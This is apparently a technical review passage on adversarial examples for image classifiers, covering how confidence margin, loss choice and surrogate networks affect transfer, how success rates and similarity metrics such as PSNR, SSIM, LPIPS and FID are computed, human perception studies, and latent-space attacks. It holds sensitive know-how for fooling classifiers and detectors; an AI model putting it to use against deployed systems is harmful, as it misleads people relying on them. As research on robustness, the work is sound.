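Carlini and Wagner suspected that adversarial examples with a larger margin on the surrogate would transfer more often. They trained two MNIST networks, each on half of the training data, made examples on one and tested them on the other. As they raised the required margin κ from 0 to 20, the share that transferred rose roughly linearly to nearly 100%, and it stayed there up to κ = 40. At κ = 20, the surrogate assigns the target class at least 485 million times the probability of any other class.

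Transfer to a defensively distilled network reached 100% only at κ = 40. A likely reason is that the distilled network's boundary lies farther away or runs in a different direction. Its larger logits alone do not explain the result, because κ is measured in the surrogate's logits. Carlini and Wagner gave no distances for these examples, so their experiment shows that a larger κ improves transfer but not how much larger the perturbation must be.

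### The elastic-net attack

Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, measured both. Their elastic-net attack adds a penalty on the L1 norm to the Carlini-Wagner objective:

$$\text{minimise} \quad c \cdot f(x') + \beta\,\lVert x' - x\rVert_1 + \lVert x' - x\rVert_2^2 \quad \text{with } x' \in [0,1]^n.$$

After each gradient step, the attack restores any pixel that has changed by β or less to its original value and reduces every larger change by β. This produces fewer but larger changes. On MNIST with κ = 0 and random targets, the average L1 norm was 17.4, compared with 22.5 for Carlini-Wagner. The L2 norm was nearly the same (2.00 compared with 1.97), and the largest single change was 0.59 compared with 0.51.

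For the transfer test, Chen and colleagues made adversarial examples on an ordinary MNIST network and tried them on a network distilled at temperature 100. The table gives the results for random targets with β = 0.001, with distances averaged over the examples that transferred.

| κ | Carlini-Wagner: success | L1 | L2 | Elastic-net: success | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% | 10.2 | 1.03 | 0.6% | 4.9 | 0.81 |
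| 5 | 3.4% | 17.4 | 1.62 | 2.5% | 13.1 | 1.69 |
| 10 | 6.5% | 22.0 | 2.00 | 8.4% | 16.5 | 1.99 |
| 15 | 22.6% | 32.5 | 2.87 | 19.2% | 22.7 | 2.53 |
| 20 | 44.4% | 38.3 | 3.32 | 37.0% | 28.4 | 2.99 |
| 25 | 62.9% | 45.4 | 3.84 | 58.0% | 34.1 | 3.45 |
| 30 | 78.1% | 49.6 | 4.15 | 76.3% | 40.2 | 3.91 |
| 35 | 84.2% | 55.6 | 4.58 | 87.9% | 45.6 | 4.32 |
| 40 | 87.4% | 61.3 | 4.98 | 95.2% | 52.3 | 4.81 |
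| 45 | 85.2% | 67.8 | 5.43 | 98.0% | 57.8 | 5.19 |
| 50 | 80.6% | 70.9 | 5.64 | 98.6% | 66.2 | 5.76 |
| 55 | 73.0% | 76.8 | 6.03 | 94.4% | 70.7 | 6.09 |
| 60 | 67.9% | 82.1 | 6.40 | 90.0% | 75.6 | 6.42 |

The transfer success rate peaked at 87.4% for the Carlini-Wagner attack, with κ = 40, and at 98.6% for the elastic-net attack, with κ = 50. The few examples that transferred at κ = 0 needed unusually small changes compared with the average L2 distance of 1.97 for all Carlini-Wagner examples at that setting. Going from κ = 0 to κ = 40 made the perturbation about two and a half times as long. If the perturbation is spread evenly over an MNIST image, the change per pixel rises from 18 to 45 brightness levels, which is hard to call imperceptible.

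Success falls at high κ because the attack can no longer find an image with the required lead on the surrogate. This is Chen and colleagues' explanation, and their results for easy and hard targets support it. With the easiest target for each image, the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded every time from κ = 35 to κ = 60. With the hardest target, its success rate peaked at 30.5% at κ = 35 and fell to zero at κ = 55. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, which limits the lead any image can reach, and hard targets reach that limit at a lower κ. Among the hardest-target examples that did transfer at κ = 40, the largest change to a pixel value averaged 0.995, so at least one pixel had typically gone almost from black to white or the reverse.

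The same limit may explain much of the elastic-net attack's advantage. Up to κ = 30, the two attacks transferred about equally well, with Carlini-Wagner slightly ahead at most values. The elastic-net attack pulled ahead only from κ = 35, when Carlini-Wagner was starting to fail on hard targets. Chen and colleagues attribute the better transfer to the L1 penalty, but their attack also uses a different optimiser, which may be better at finding images with very large leads.

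It is less clear why Carlini and Wagner reached 100% at κ = 40 when Chen and colleagues, who say they used the same setup, got 87.4%. One possible reason is the choice of target, since Chen and colleagues also got 100% with the easiest targets. Another is that they ran the search for 1,000 steps for each value of $c$, while Carlini and Wagner generally used 10,000. The two teams may also have counted failures on the surrogate differently.

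### Confidence or just a larger perturbation?

In a linear classifier, κ improves transfer only by making the perturbation longer. Suppose the image is at a distance of 2 from both the surrogate's boundary and the receiving network's boundary, and the directions perpendicular to the two boundaries differ by 60 degrees. Moving the image a distance $s$ straight towards the surrogate's boundary moves it $s \cos 60° = s/2$ towards the other one. The image must therefore move by 4 to fool both networks. This puts it 2 past the surrogate's boundary, which requires κ = 5 if the gradient has length 2.5. If the directions were at right angles, no κ would be enough.

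In a deep network, a larger κ can change the direction of the perturbation as well as its size, so confidence might help for reasons other than size. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*, report figures that help separate the two effects. They made examples on one or three ordinary MNIST networks and tested them on a network trained to resist L-infinity changes of up to 0.3. Each cell gives the success rate and the average L2 distance of the successful examples. Projected gradient descent has no κ, so its row shows the budget with the highest success rate.

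| Attack | Targeted, 1 surrogate | Targeted, 3 surrogates | Untargeted, 1 surrogate | Untargeted, 3 surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 10 | 0.1%, 1.11 | 1.1%, 2.48 | 1.8%, 0.80 | 4.9%, 1.70 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 30 | 4.8%, 3.24 | 69.4%, 4.86 | 8.5%, 2.37 | 71.3%, 3.70 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 50 | 51.5%, 5.46 | 92.9%, 8.04 | 46.9%, 3.87 | 99.1%, 5.60 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 70 | 75.8%, 7.50 | 34.8%, 10.88 | 89.7%, 5.38 | 99.0%, 8.10 |
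| Projected gradient descent | 41.2%, 10.18 | 68.5%, 8.95 | 99.7%, 11.52 | 99.9%, 13.27 |

In the targeted test with three surrogates, Carlini-Wagner at κ = 50 transferred more often than projected gradient descent even though its L2 distance was smaller, so perturbation size alone does not explain these results. The comparison is imperfect because projected gradient descent had an L-infinity budget and spread its changes over the whole image.

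Targeted examples made on three surrogates with κ = 30 transferred more often than those made on one surrogate with κ = 50, even though their perturbations were shorter, so a high κ does not explain these transfers. Using three surrogates probably forced the attack to use a direction that works on several networks.

The elastic-net results in the same paper show that transfer can change even when κ is fixed. With three surrogates, κ = 10 and a random target, Sharma and Chen raised β from 0.0001 to 0.01, and success rose from 1.4% to 27.4%. The L1 norm fell from 31.7 to 25.8, but the L2 norm rose from 2.44 to 3.21 and the largest single change rose from 0.61 to 0.88. The receiving network had been trained only on changes of up to 0.3, so a few large changes were probably an effective way to attack it.

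Raising κ is therefore useful for pushing an attack past the boundary, but the direction it takes from there matters at least as much. A larger κ also removes the small logit margin that some detectors use to identify adversarial inputs.

### Logit losses for targeted transfer

Targeted transfer is harder than untargeted transfer because both networks must output the same wrong class. In Sharma and Chen's tests with one surrogate, untargeted examples with an average L2 distance of 5.38 transferred 89.7% of the time, while targeted ones at 5.46 transferred 51.5% of the time.

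Research on targeted transfer mostly uses a fixed budget, so researchers can increase the target's lead without raising the limit on the perturbation. As *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) recounts, Zhao and colleagues argued in 2021 that earlier work had overestimated the difficulty of targeted transfer by stopping attacks after a few iterations. With enough iterations, even simple methods transferred well. Replacing cross-entropy with a plain logit loss improved the results by a large margin:

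$$L_{\text{logit}} = -z_t.$$

The gradient of this loss with respect to the target's logit is always −1. For cross-entropy it is $-(1 - p_t)$, whose magnitude shrinks as the surrogate becomes more confident in the target. If the target leads a single rival by 10 logits, the magnitude is only about 0.00005. Cross-entropy therefore acts much like a loss with a built-in κ, because soon after the target wins, a larger lead barely lowers the loss.

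Weng and colleagues, in *Logit Margin Matters* (2023), made adversarial examples on a ResNet-50 and tested them on the older VGG-16. With cross-entropy, the target class's margin over the other classes rose quickly in the first few iterations and then levelled off. With the logit loss, it kept rising, and far more examples transferred. The logit loss also raised the logits of other wrong classes, which wastes part of the optimization effort.

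Weng and colleagues therefore went back to cross-entropy but calibrated the logits first. The simplest version divides them by a temperature. In the example with a lead of 10, a temperature of 5 reduces the effective lead to 2 and raises the gradient from 0.00005 to 0.12 (before the division by 5 that the chain rule adds), so the attack keeps increasing the lead. The other two versions are based on the logit margin and on an angle. In a follow-up, *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024), a version that normalises the logits also outperformed the plain logit loss.

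These experiments are the best evidence that a larger confidence margin helps beyond the effect of the extra distance it usually requires. They don't completely isolate the margin's effect, because changing the loss also changes the perturbation's direction and how much of the budget it uses.

Many comparisons of targeted attacks use an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows that changing the surrogate can also produce high targeted success under this generous budget, so results in this setting can overstate how well an attack method transfers. The paper also tests 4/255 but describes that budget as too strict for targeted attacks.

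### The surrogate and the content of the image

The choice of surrogate also strongly affects untargeted attacks. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) ran nine attacks across 181 networks with budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Against undefended CIFAR-10 networks, undefended surrogates lowered accuracy by 49 percentage points more than the best defended surrogate did. Against defended networks, even the least effective defended surrogate lowered accuracy by 4.6 points more than the undefended ones did. How robust the defended surrogate was mattered little. An attacker who knows whether the target is defended may therefore gain more from a matching surrogate than from a larger confidence margin on a mismatched one.

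Adversarial examples can also fool their surrogate almost every time but rarely transfer. In *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to alter pictures of a chosen subject until a ResNet-50 predicted a target class. This worked for 93.3% of 600 subject-target pairs, but other classifiers put the target among their top five classes only 2.2% of the time. Adding an object to the background raised this rate to between 3% and 7% when the object came from another class, and to between 34% and 55% when it came from the target class.

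Jiang and colleagues explain the pattern with a bound that does not involve the surrogate's confidence. They imagine an ideal classifier that judges images by their real content and gives the target a lead of γ in probability. Let $D$ be an upper limit on the average divergence (a measure of disagreement between two sets of probabilities) between this ideal and the classifiers the attacker wants to fool. The share of those classifiers that predict the target is then at least

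$$1 - \frac{2D}{\gamma^2}.$$

If a classifier does not predict the target, its class probabilities must differ from the ideal ones by at least γ in total, which implies a divergence of at least $\gamma^2/2$. If the average divergence is at most $D$, no more than $2D/\gamma^2$ of the classifiers can miss the target. With $D$ = 0.05 and γ = 0.5, at least 60% of them must predict it. With γ = 0.3, $2D/\gamma^2$ exceeds 1, so the bound gives no guarantee.

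The ideal classifier would still assign an ordinary adversarial example to its original class, so γ is negative and the bound does not apply. The bound covers only images that really look more like the target than like anything else. This condition is strict, and some of the measured gain presumably comes from classifiers correctly recognising the object in the background.

### Attacks on internal representations

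A perturbation that is strong on its surrogate can still fail on other networks if it changes a network's internal representation rather than the image. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) prove this for a simple case in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. One network computes $w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its internal representation of the image, and a second computes the same output from a rotated representation. Any change to the image affects both outputs equally. A change $\delta$ to the representation shifts the first output by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second by $w \cdot Q\delta$, where $Q$ is the rotation between the two representations.

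If the rotation is random, the effect on the second network is as likely to help the attacker as to hurt. Its typical size, relative to the effect on the first network, is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ for a representation with $H$ dimensions, or 3.5% with 512 dimensions. Making the perturbation ten times larger increases both effects tenfold but does not correct the perturbation's direction.

Gupta and colleagues then trained ten CIFAR-10 networks of the same design from different random starting points. They optimised a single perturbation, applied either to the pixels or at one of four internal layers, to make a network classify 20 images of one class as another. The pixel perturbations worked about as well or slightly worse on new networks than on the ones they were made for. Those made at internal layers mostly failed to transfer, with occasional success at the first layer, where the networks'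 representations had probably diverged least. A larger ε made the attack stronger on its source network but did not improve transfer. However, the smallest ε tested, 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, is about eight times the usual 8/255, so the result is weak evidence about whether a larger ε helps transfer at ordinary budgets.

The result does not apply to attacks in the latent space of an image generator. In these attacks, the attacker decodes the altered latent code into an ordinary image before any classifier receives it, and *Latent Transfer Attack* reports that such images do transfer.

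## Measuring the quality of an adversarial image

Papers usually report an attack's success rate and one or more similarity scores. Both depend on how researchers compute them, and both can look good even when an image no longer shows the original object.

### What counts as a success

The simplest untargeted success rate is the share of altered images that the classifier labels wrongly, including those it got wrong before the attack. Suppose a classifier has a clean accuracy of 20%, so it labels 200 of 1,000 unaltered images correctly. An attack that changes nothing then has a success rate of 80%. If a real attack fools the classifier on 50 of the 200 correctly labeled images, the rate rises to 85%, although the attack worked on only 25% of those images.

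Dividing by the images that the model first classified correctly removes this head start. If $a$ is the clean accuracy and $a'$ the accuracy under attack, the success rate is

$$s = \frac{a - a'}{a}.$$

In the example, this is (0.20 − 0.15)/0.20 = 25%. The formula assumes that the attack never turns a wrong label into a right one. The choice of denominator hardly matters for an accurate model. At 99% clean accuracy, 25% corresponds to 25.75% over all images.

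*Latent Magic* (Zheng, 2023) uses the same relative fall in accuracy for attacks that encode an image, alter the code and decode it. Encoding and decoding can change the predicted label even without an attack, so Zheng measures $a$ on images that were encoded and decoded with the code left unaltered.

Targeted counting has a much lower starting point. If the model's 800 mistakes are spread evenly over nine wrong classes, a random wrong target matches about 89 of them by chance, or 8.9% of all images. With 1,000 classes, it matches fewer than one. Untargeted counting also gives every error the same weight, however serious, so a dog labeled as a similar breed counts as much as one labeled "truck". *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) points out that many studies report untargeted transfer without checking which wrong classes the model predicts.

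*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke et al., 2025), a framework for testing adversarial images on people, counts only images that the model initially classifies correctly. It also excludes images with more than one valid label, because an attacker could otherwise claim success when the model only switches from one valid label to another.

Some researchers filter more strictly. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) uses 496 images that five classifiers all labelled correctly with a probability of at least 0.98, which means the correct class's logit is at least 3.9 above any other. This filter prevents images that were already misclassified from counting as successes, but it also removes the correctly classified images that were probably easiest to attack, so the success rates are not comparable with rates over a whole test set.

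Measured quality also depends on which model evaluates the images. Transfer studies use an independent model rather than the one under attack. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) calculates the transfer rate only over examples that already fooled the source model, whereas *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022) calculates it over all images.

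These counts can differ widely, as they did for two colour-changing attacks that Fazlija and colleagues tested. NCF fooled its target on 92% of images, and cAdv did so on 31%. A second network, an ordinary ResNet-50, then misclassified 34% of NCF's successful examples and 25% of cAdv's, so the attacks look similar by that measure. As a share of all the images, those misclassified examples come to 32% for NCF and 8% for cAdv.

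*Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* also multiplies the success rate by an average reward that falls as the images change more. This single score makes attacks easy to rank, but an attack with a 90% success rate and an average reward of 0.5 scores the same as one with a 50% success rate and an average reward of 0.9.

A success rate is also a poor measure of image quality. In tests on medical images, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) found only weak correlations between success and three measures of image change. When the perturbation budget rose from 2/255 to 32/255, black-box success against convolutional networks rose only from 75.5% to 79.0%. The rate would also be high and flat if the model had misclassified many of the images before the attack, so such figures are hard to interpret without the model's accuracy on clean images.

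### PSNR and its link to L2

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the average squared change on a logarithmic scale, in decibels. For an image with $n$ pixel values between 0 and 1,

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{MSE}}, \qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2}{n}.$$

It is 0 dB if every value changes by the full range and infinite if the images are identical. The root-mean-square change is the square root of the MSE, so solving for it gives

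$$\text{RMS} = 10^{-\text{PSNR}/20}, \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2 = \sqrt{n}\cdot 10^{-\text{PSNR}/20}.$$

At a PSNR of 40 dB, for example, the root-mean-square change is 0.01, or about 2.6 brightness levels out of 255. The L2 norm is then 0.55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 3.9 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Lowering the PSNR by 6 dB roughly doubles the change, and lowering it by 20 dB makes the change ten times larger. The root-mean-square change cannot exceed the largest single change, so an L-infinity budget of 8/255 guarantees a PSNR of at least 30.1 dB.

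The conversion is exact for one image but not for an average. If two images have PSNRs of 20 and 40 dB, their changes are 0.1 and 0.01, which average 0.055. Converting the average PSNR of 30 dB gives only 0.032. An L2 norm calculated from a paper's average PSNR is therefore usually too low.

For images of the same size, PSNR contains the same information as the L2 norm and shares its main weakness, which is that it ignores where the changes are and what pattern they form. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel can greatly lower its PSNR, though hardly anyone would notice the shift.

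### SSIM

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern. Hameed and György (2021), in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, give its usual form as

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{C_1 + 2\,\bar{x}\,\bar{x}'}{C_1 + \bar{x}^2 + \bar{x}'^2}\cdot\frac{C_2 + 2\,\text{cov}(x, x')}{C_2 + \sigma^2 + \sigma'^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{x}'$ are the mean pixel values of the two images, $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ their standard deviations, and $\text{cov}(x, x')$ their covariance. For pixels between 0 and 1, the constants are $C_1 = 0.0001$ and $C_2 = 0.0009$, which keep the denominators away from zero. Programs normally compute SSIM in a small window that slides across the image and then average the results. The range is −1 to 1. Identical images score 1, and a reversed pattern, as in a photographic negative, can score close to −1.

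For a patch with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, brightening every pixel by 0.1 gives an SSIM of 0.98, while adding unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives 0.89. PSNR is 20 dB in both cases. If the patch is almost uniform, with a standard deviation of 0.02, the same noise lowers SSIM to 0.15. People also notice noise more on a smooth background. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity*, criticise the Carlini-Wagner attack for leaving visible noise in smooth areas.

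SSIM still gives some similar images low scores and some different images high scores. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) measured an SSIM of only 0.36 between a picture of a horse and a slightly shifted and rotated copy. Pictures of two different animals scored 0.89, and a portrait scored 0.95 against a version with another person's face. Noisy copies of the original animal picture and portrait scored lower, at 0.77 and 0.87.

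### LPIPS and FID

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) compares two images by the activations they produce inside a neural network. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, use a version without learned weights. At each position in each layer, the program scales the list of activations to length 1. It then divides by the square root of the number of positions in the layer, so that large layers do not dominate, and joins all the layers into one long vector $\phi(x)$. The distance is

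$$d(x, x') = \lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert_2.$$

If one position has activations (3, 4) in the first image and (4, 3) in the second, scaling gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which are 0.28 apart. Activations of (6, 8) count as identical to (3, 4). The distance is 0 for identical images and, in this version, at most $2\sqrt{L}$ for $L$ layers. The original LPIPS also weights the activations to fit human judgements. LPIPS values depend on the network and the weights, so scores from different versions are not comparable.

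Some changes that greatly reduce PSNR have little effect on LPIPS, but a low LPIPS score does not prove that a change is invisible. *RAID* (2025), a set of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, does not describe its perturbations as imperceptible even at a budget of 8/255, where average LPIPS was 0.09 and SSIM was 0.85. At 16/255 and 32/255, LPIPS rose to 0.24 and 0.40, and SSIM fell to 0.63 and 0.47.

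The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two sets of images, not two images. A network called Inception turns each image into a list of features. FID summarises each set by the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of those features, and then computes

$$\text{FID} = \lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert_2^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

With a single feature, FID reduces to $(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2$. It is zero when the means and covariances match, and it has no upper limit.

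FID compares sets of images, so a low FID is evidence that the adversarial images look realistic as a group, but not that each one resembles its own original. If an attack swapped every cat picture with a dog picture from the same set, the set would be unchanged and FID would be zero.

Zheng also points out that if the attack targets Inception, it distorts the features that FID relies on, so the score no longer measures how different the images look.

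Fazlija and colleagues found that Fréchet distances contradicted people's ratings. They used features from a newer network, DINOv2, so their figures are not FID scores. NCF, the attack whose images people rated as most clearly modified, had by far the best distance, at 147, while the other five attacks ranged from 548 to 1,865. Sample size may explain some of this gap, because small sets tend to inflate the Fréchet distance. They scored only successful examples, and NCF had about 2,700 of these, while the attack with the worst distance had about 240.

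### Norms and human judgement

Sharif and colleagues tested whether a small Lp distance guarantees that people see the same thing. They asked 399 people to label images from ten classes. Each participant saw either unaltered images, images altered to fool only a network, or images altered to mislead people as well. The table gives the share of labels that were correct.

| Norm and data | Distance | Unaltered | Altered to fool a network | Altered to mislead people too |
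|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | 4% to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Images at about the same distance from the original could be easy or nearly impossible to label correctly. For the L0 test, a researcher edited the digits by hand until they looked like other digits. For the other two tests, the team used SSIM to steer the attack towards or away from the original's structure. Conversely, a slight shift or rotation can move a picture by more than 15 in L2 while leaving it looking the same.

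These results concern what the norms permit at distances larger than ordinary attacks produce. The L2 distance of 6 is about 18 times the average that Carlini and Wagner needed for a random target on CIFAR-10, and the L∞ distance of 0.1 is more than three times the usual limit of 8/255.

Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, reached a more favourable result for L2. They made 360 adversarial images from 12 ImageNet photographs, using six attacks at five settings each. Eighteen people saw each image beside its original and rated the damage from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible). The next table gives the absolute rank correlation between the ratings and some of the metrics. MAD (Most Apparent Distortion) models human vision.

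| Metric | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| MAD | 0.973 |
| PSNR | 0.958 |
| L2 | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.939 |
| L0 | 0.915 |
| L-infinity | 0.645 |

All the images had the same size, so PSNR and L2 must rank them identically and therefore have the same correlation. Fezza and colleagues conclude that Lp norms are unsuitable, but their figures support this mainly for L-infinity.

The two studies are compatible. Sharif and colleagues held the distance roughly constant and changed the pattern. Fezza and colleagues varied the amount of damage widely, for instance by raising DeepFool's overshoot from 0.25 to 500 and the Carlini-Wagner attack's κ from 10 to 70. Over a range that wide, almost any measure of size can separate a faint change from a ruined picture. L2 is therefore reasonable for comparing the damage one kind of attack does at different strengths, but it poorly predicts which of two different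 changes looks worse.

The evidence on LPIPS is similarly split. Laidlaw and colleagues tested seven types of perturbation at several strengths and found that LPIPS correlated well with human judgement. Fazlija and colleagues instead compared images made by the same attack, and found that none of 15 metrics, including PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, reliably tracked human ratings across six attacks. The most consistent metric, TOPIQ, had a rank correlation of 0.46 for one attack but below 0.3 for the other five. Noise in the ratings explains only part of this. NCF's images averaged fewer than two ratings each, but images from an attack called AdvPP had about ten each, and no metric's correlation for that attack exceeded 0.1.

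### Attacks that optimise a similarity metric

Many researchers have responded to the weaknesses of Lp norms by using another metric in the attack. Hameed and György use Carlini and Wagner's untargeted loss with κ = 0, but use SSIM instead of a norm to limit the change. SSIM is awkward to optimise as a whole, so they set separate limits on its brightness factor and its contrast-and-pattern factor. *Can Perceptual Guidance Lead to Semantically Explainable Adversarial Perturbations?* (2021) splits SSIM the same way to obtain a convex problem, and shows an altered MNIST "4" with an SSIM of 0.95.

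In Hameed and György's tests on an MNIST network trained to resist attacks, projected gradient descent succeeded on 7% of images, while the elastic-net attack and the SSIM attack succeeded on all or nearly all. The elastic-net attack turned one "3" into a barely recognisable image. A version of the SSIM attack that started from this image produced one that people could easily read. The two images had almost the same L1, L2 and L-infinity distances from the original (10.95, 2.69 and 1.0 for the elastic-net image, and 10.88, 2.67 and 0.99 for the SSIM image), but their SSIM scores were 0.39 and 0.58 respectively.

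Other attacks use different metrics. *Demiguise Attack* (2021) replaces the distance in the Carlini-Wagner loss with one based on deep features, much like LPIPS. According to *DASH*, PerC-AL adds up the colour differences that a standard model of human vision predicts. Laidlaw and colleagues maximise the logit gap while keeping the LPIPS distance below a limit. Their attack reduced the accuracy of the most robust classifier they tested to 2.4% on 100 ImageNet classes.

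An attack that minimises a metric will do well on it. The optimiser searches for changes that fool the classifier but barely affect the metric, and people will notice some of them. In the SSIM example above, brightening a whole patch by 0.1 lowered SSIM by only 0.02.

The results of Luo and colleagues allow a rough estimate of this advantage. They test their attack with and without a penalty on changes to the image's low frequencies (its broad shapes and smooth areas), and they also score attacks by low-frequency change. On CIFAR-10, adding the penalty cut this score by more than half, from 0.07 to 0.03, while the L2 norm fell only from 0.29 to 0.26 and FID from 5.73 to 5.03. The penalty improved all three scores, but it had by far the largest effect on the one it was designed to reduce.

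A metric computed by a neural network is especially vulnerable, because the attacker can fool that network too. Laidlaw and colleagues distinguish attacks that compute LPIPS with the classifier under attack from those that use a separate network. A fair comparison of attacks needs at least one metric that none of them optimises, computed by a network that none of them targets.

### Human studies from 2025 and 2026

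The most direct check is to ask people, but the answer depends on the task. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a study in which 330 people saw examples of clean and perturbed images, then each judged 50 bird photographs. They did poorly at budgets of 1/255 and 2/255, but spotted most perturbed images at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255, a budget many papers treat as imperceptible.

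Other studies found much lower detection at the same budget. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten groups of people judged 25 clean images and 25 images perturbed to fool vision-language models. They flagged 42% of the perturbed images at 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) tested protective noise on face photographs, using 30 pairs of original and altered images per budget. Participants were right 60.8% of the time at 8/255. At 4/255 they were wrong 65% of the time, which the paper treats as chance.

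The attacks, images and instructions all differed, so these figures do not establish a single visibility threshold. Interpreting a detection rate also requires the false-alarm rate, because a person who calls every image perturbed detects 100% of the perturbed ones.

In a second test, *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* showed ten people 40 perturbed images, ten from each of four attacks, and had them pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of one attack's images, 54% of another's and about 30% from each of the other two. Because everyone had to choose half the images, these rates rank the attacks but do not measure how often people would notice each one. *IAP* (2025) instead showed pairs of images and let people answer that both looked clean. Its 28 participants, all with a machine-learning background, identified 4.2% of its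 adversarial patches and 94.5% of an older method's.

Fazlija and colleagues ran the most careful of these studies. They screened participants for colour vision and attention, and 346 people completed the task. Each rated 50 real photographs and 50 adversarial ones from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), without seeing an image's original beside it. The researchers then used an equivalence test, which requires evidence that the average ratings differ by less than 0.2 points, because an ordinary significance test can miss a difference when there is too little data.

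None of the six attacks passed. AdvPP came closest, with an average of −0.52 against 0.59 for real photographs, a gap of 1.11 points, but it fooled the classifier on only 8% of images. NCF fooled it on 92% and had a gap of 2.72 points. The classifier was trained to resist small pixel changes, which probably forced the attacks to make larger ones, so the same attacks might produce better-looking images against an undefended network.

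### Whether the true label survives

An untargeted attack normally counts as successful when the classifier's label differs from the original one. The new label is an error only if the original label is still correct. A small pixel budget is meant to keep it correct, but a large change to shape or content may make it wrong. Suppose an attack edits 100 pictures and the classifier changes its label on 80 of them. If people agree with the new label on 30 of those 80, the attack has succeeded on at most 50.

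Whether an adversarial image keeps its original label is a separate question from whether it looks realistic or whether the change is visible. A generator could turn a handwritten "3" into a natural-looking "8", and a classifier that answered "8" would be right. A "3" covered in obvious noise keeps its label even though the change is visible. In the study by Sharif and colleagues, nearly all participants gave the hand-edited digits a different label from the original, and those who did were confident in their answers.

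Even a small L2 distance from the original does not guarantee that an adversarial image keeps its true label. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows a "7" and a "9" from MNIST that are only 3.21 apart. In the transfer tests by Chen and colleagues, Carlini-Wagner examples with κ = 40 had moved farther, by 4.98 on average. Most of those images probably kept their true label, because the attack was not designed to draw another digit.

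Fazlija and colleagues therefore require in their definition that most people would give the image the same label before and after the change, and that the classifier disagree with that label. Their raters judged how modified an image looked, not what it showed, so the study does not test whether the label people would give stayed the same. This matters for some of the attacks they chose, such as ACA, whose output they describe as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals.

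Testing the condition requires people to label the altered image without having seen the original. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) provides an interface for this, with one button per class and another for "cannot tell". Without that last button, people who recognise nothing would have to guess, and with ten classes they would be right about 10% of the time. This check matters most for targeted attacks that change an image's content, because adding a dog to the image is the surest way to make a classifier answer "dog".

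## How attacks in latent space work without a pixel budget

An attacker who works in latent space changes the latent code from which a generative model produces an image, rather than changing the pixels directly. The model can produce only certain kinds of images, and this restriction partly replaces the pixel budget ε. It does not keep the result close to a particular original, so most latent attacks add another limit or penalty.

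### Codes, encoders and decoders

An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder $E$ compresses an image $x$ into a short list of numbers, the code $z = E(x)$, and the decoder $D$ expands the code into an image again. *SPAT* (Swain, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) uses codes of 256 numbers for CIFAR-10 images, which consist of 3,072 numbers. Training makes the decoded image resemble the original. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), training also pulls the codes of the training images towards a simple distribution, usually a normal one, so that nearby codes tend to decode to plausible images too.

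The generator of a generative adversarial network (GAN) also turns codes into images, but it has no encoder, so an attacker must first find a code that reproduces the given photograph. Creswell and Bharath (2018) call this step inversion in *Inverting The Generator Of A Generative Adversarial Network*, and use the remaining difference between the photograph and its reproduction to measure what a generator can and cannot depict.

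A latent diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion combines a VAE with a network that removes noise from latent codes in many small steps. An attacker can use the VAE alone, as Zheng and *Latent Transfer Attack* do, or include some of the denoising steps.

### The general attack

Most white-box latent attacks follow the same steps:

1. Encode the image to get the starting code $z_0 = E(x)$.
2. Decode the current code, run the classifier on the result and compute the loss.
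3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the code, and change the code accordingly.
4. Decode the new code and test the label. Repeat from step 2 until the attack succeeds or the steps run out.

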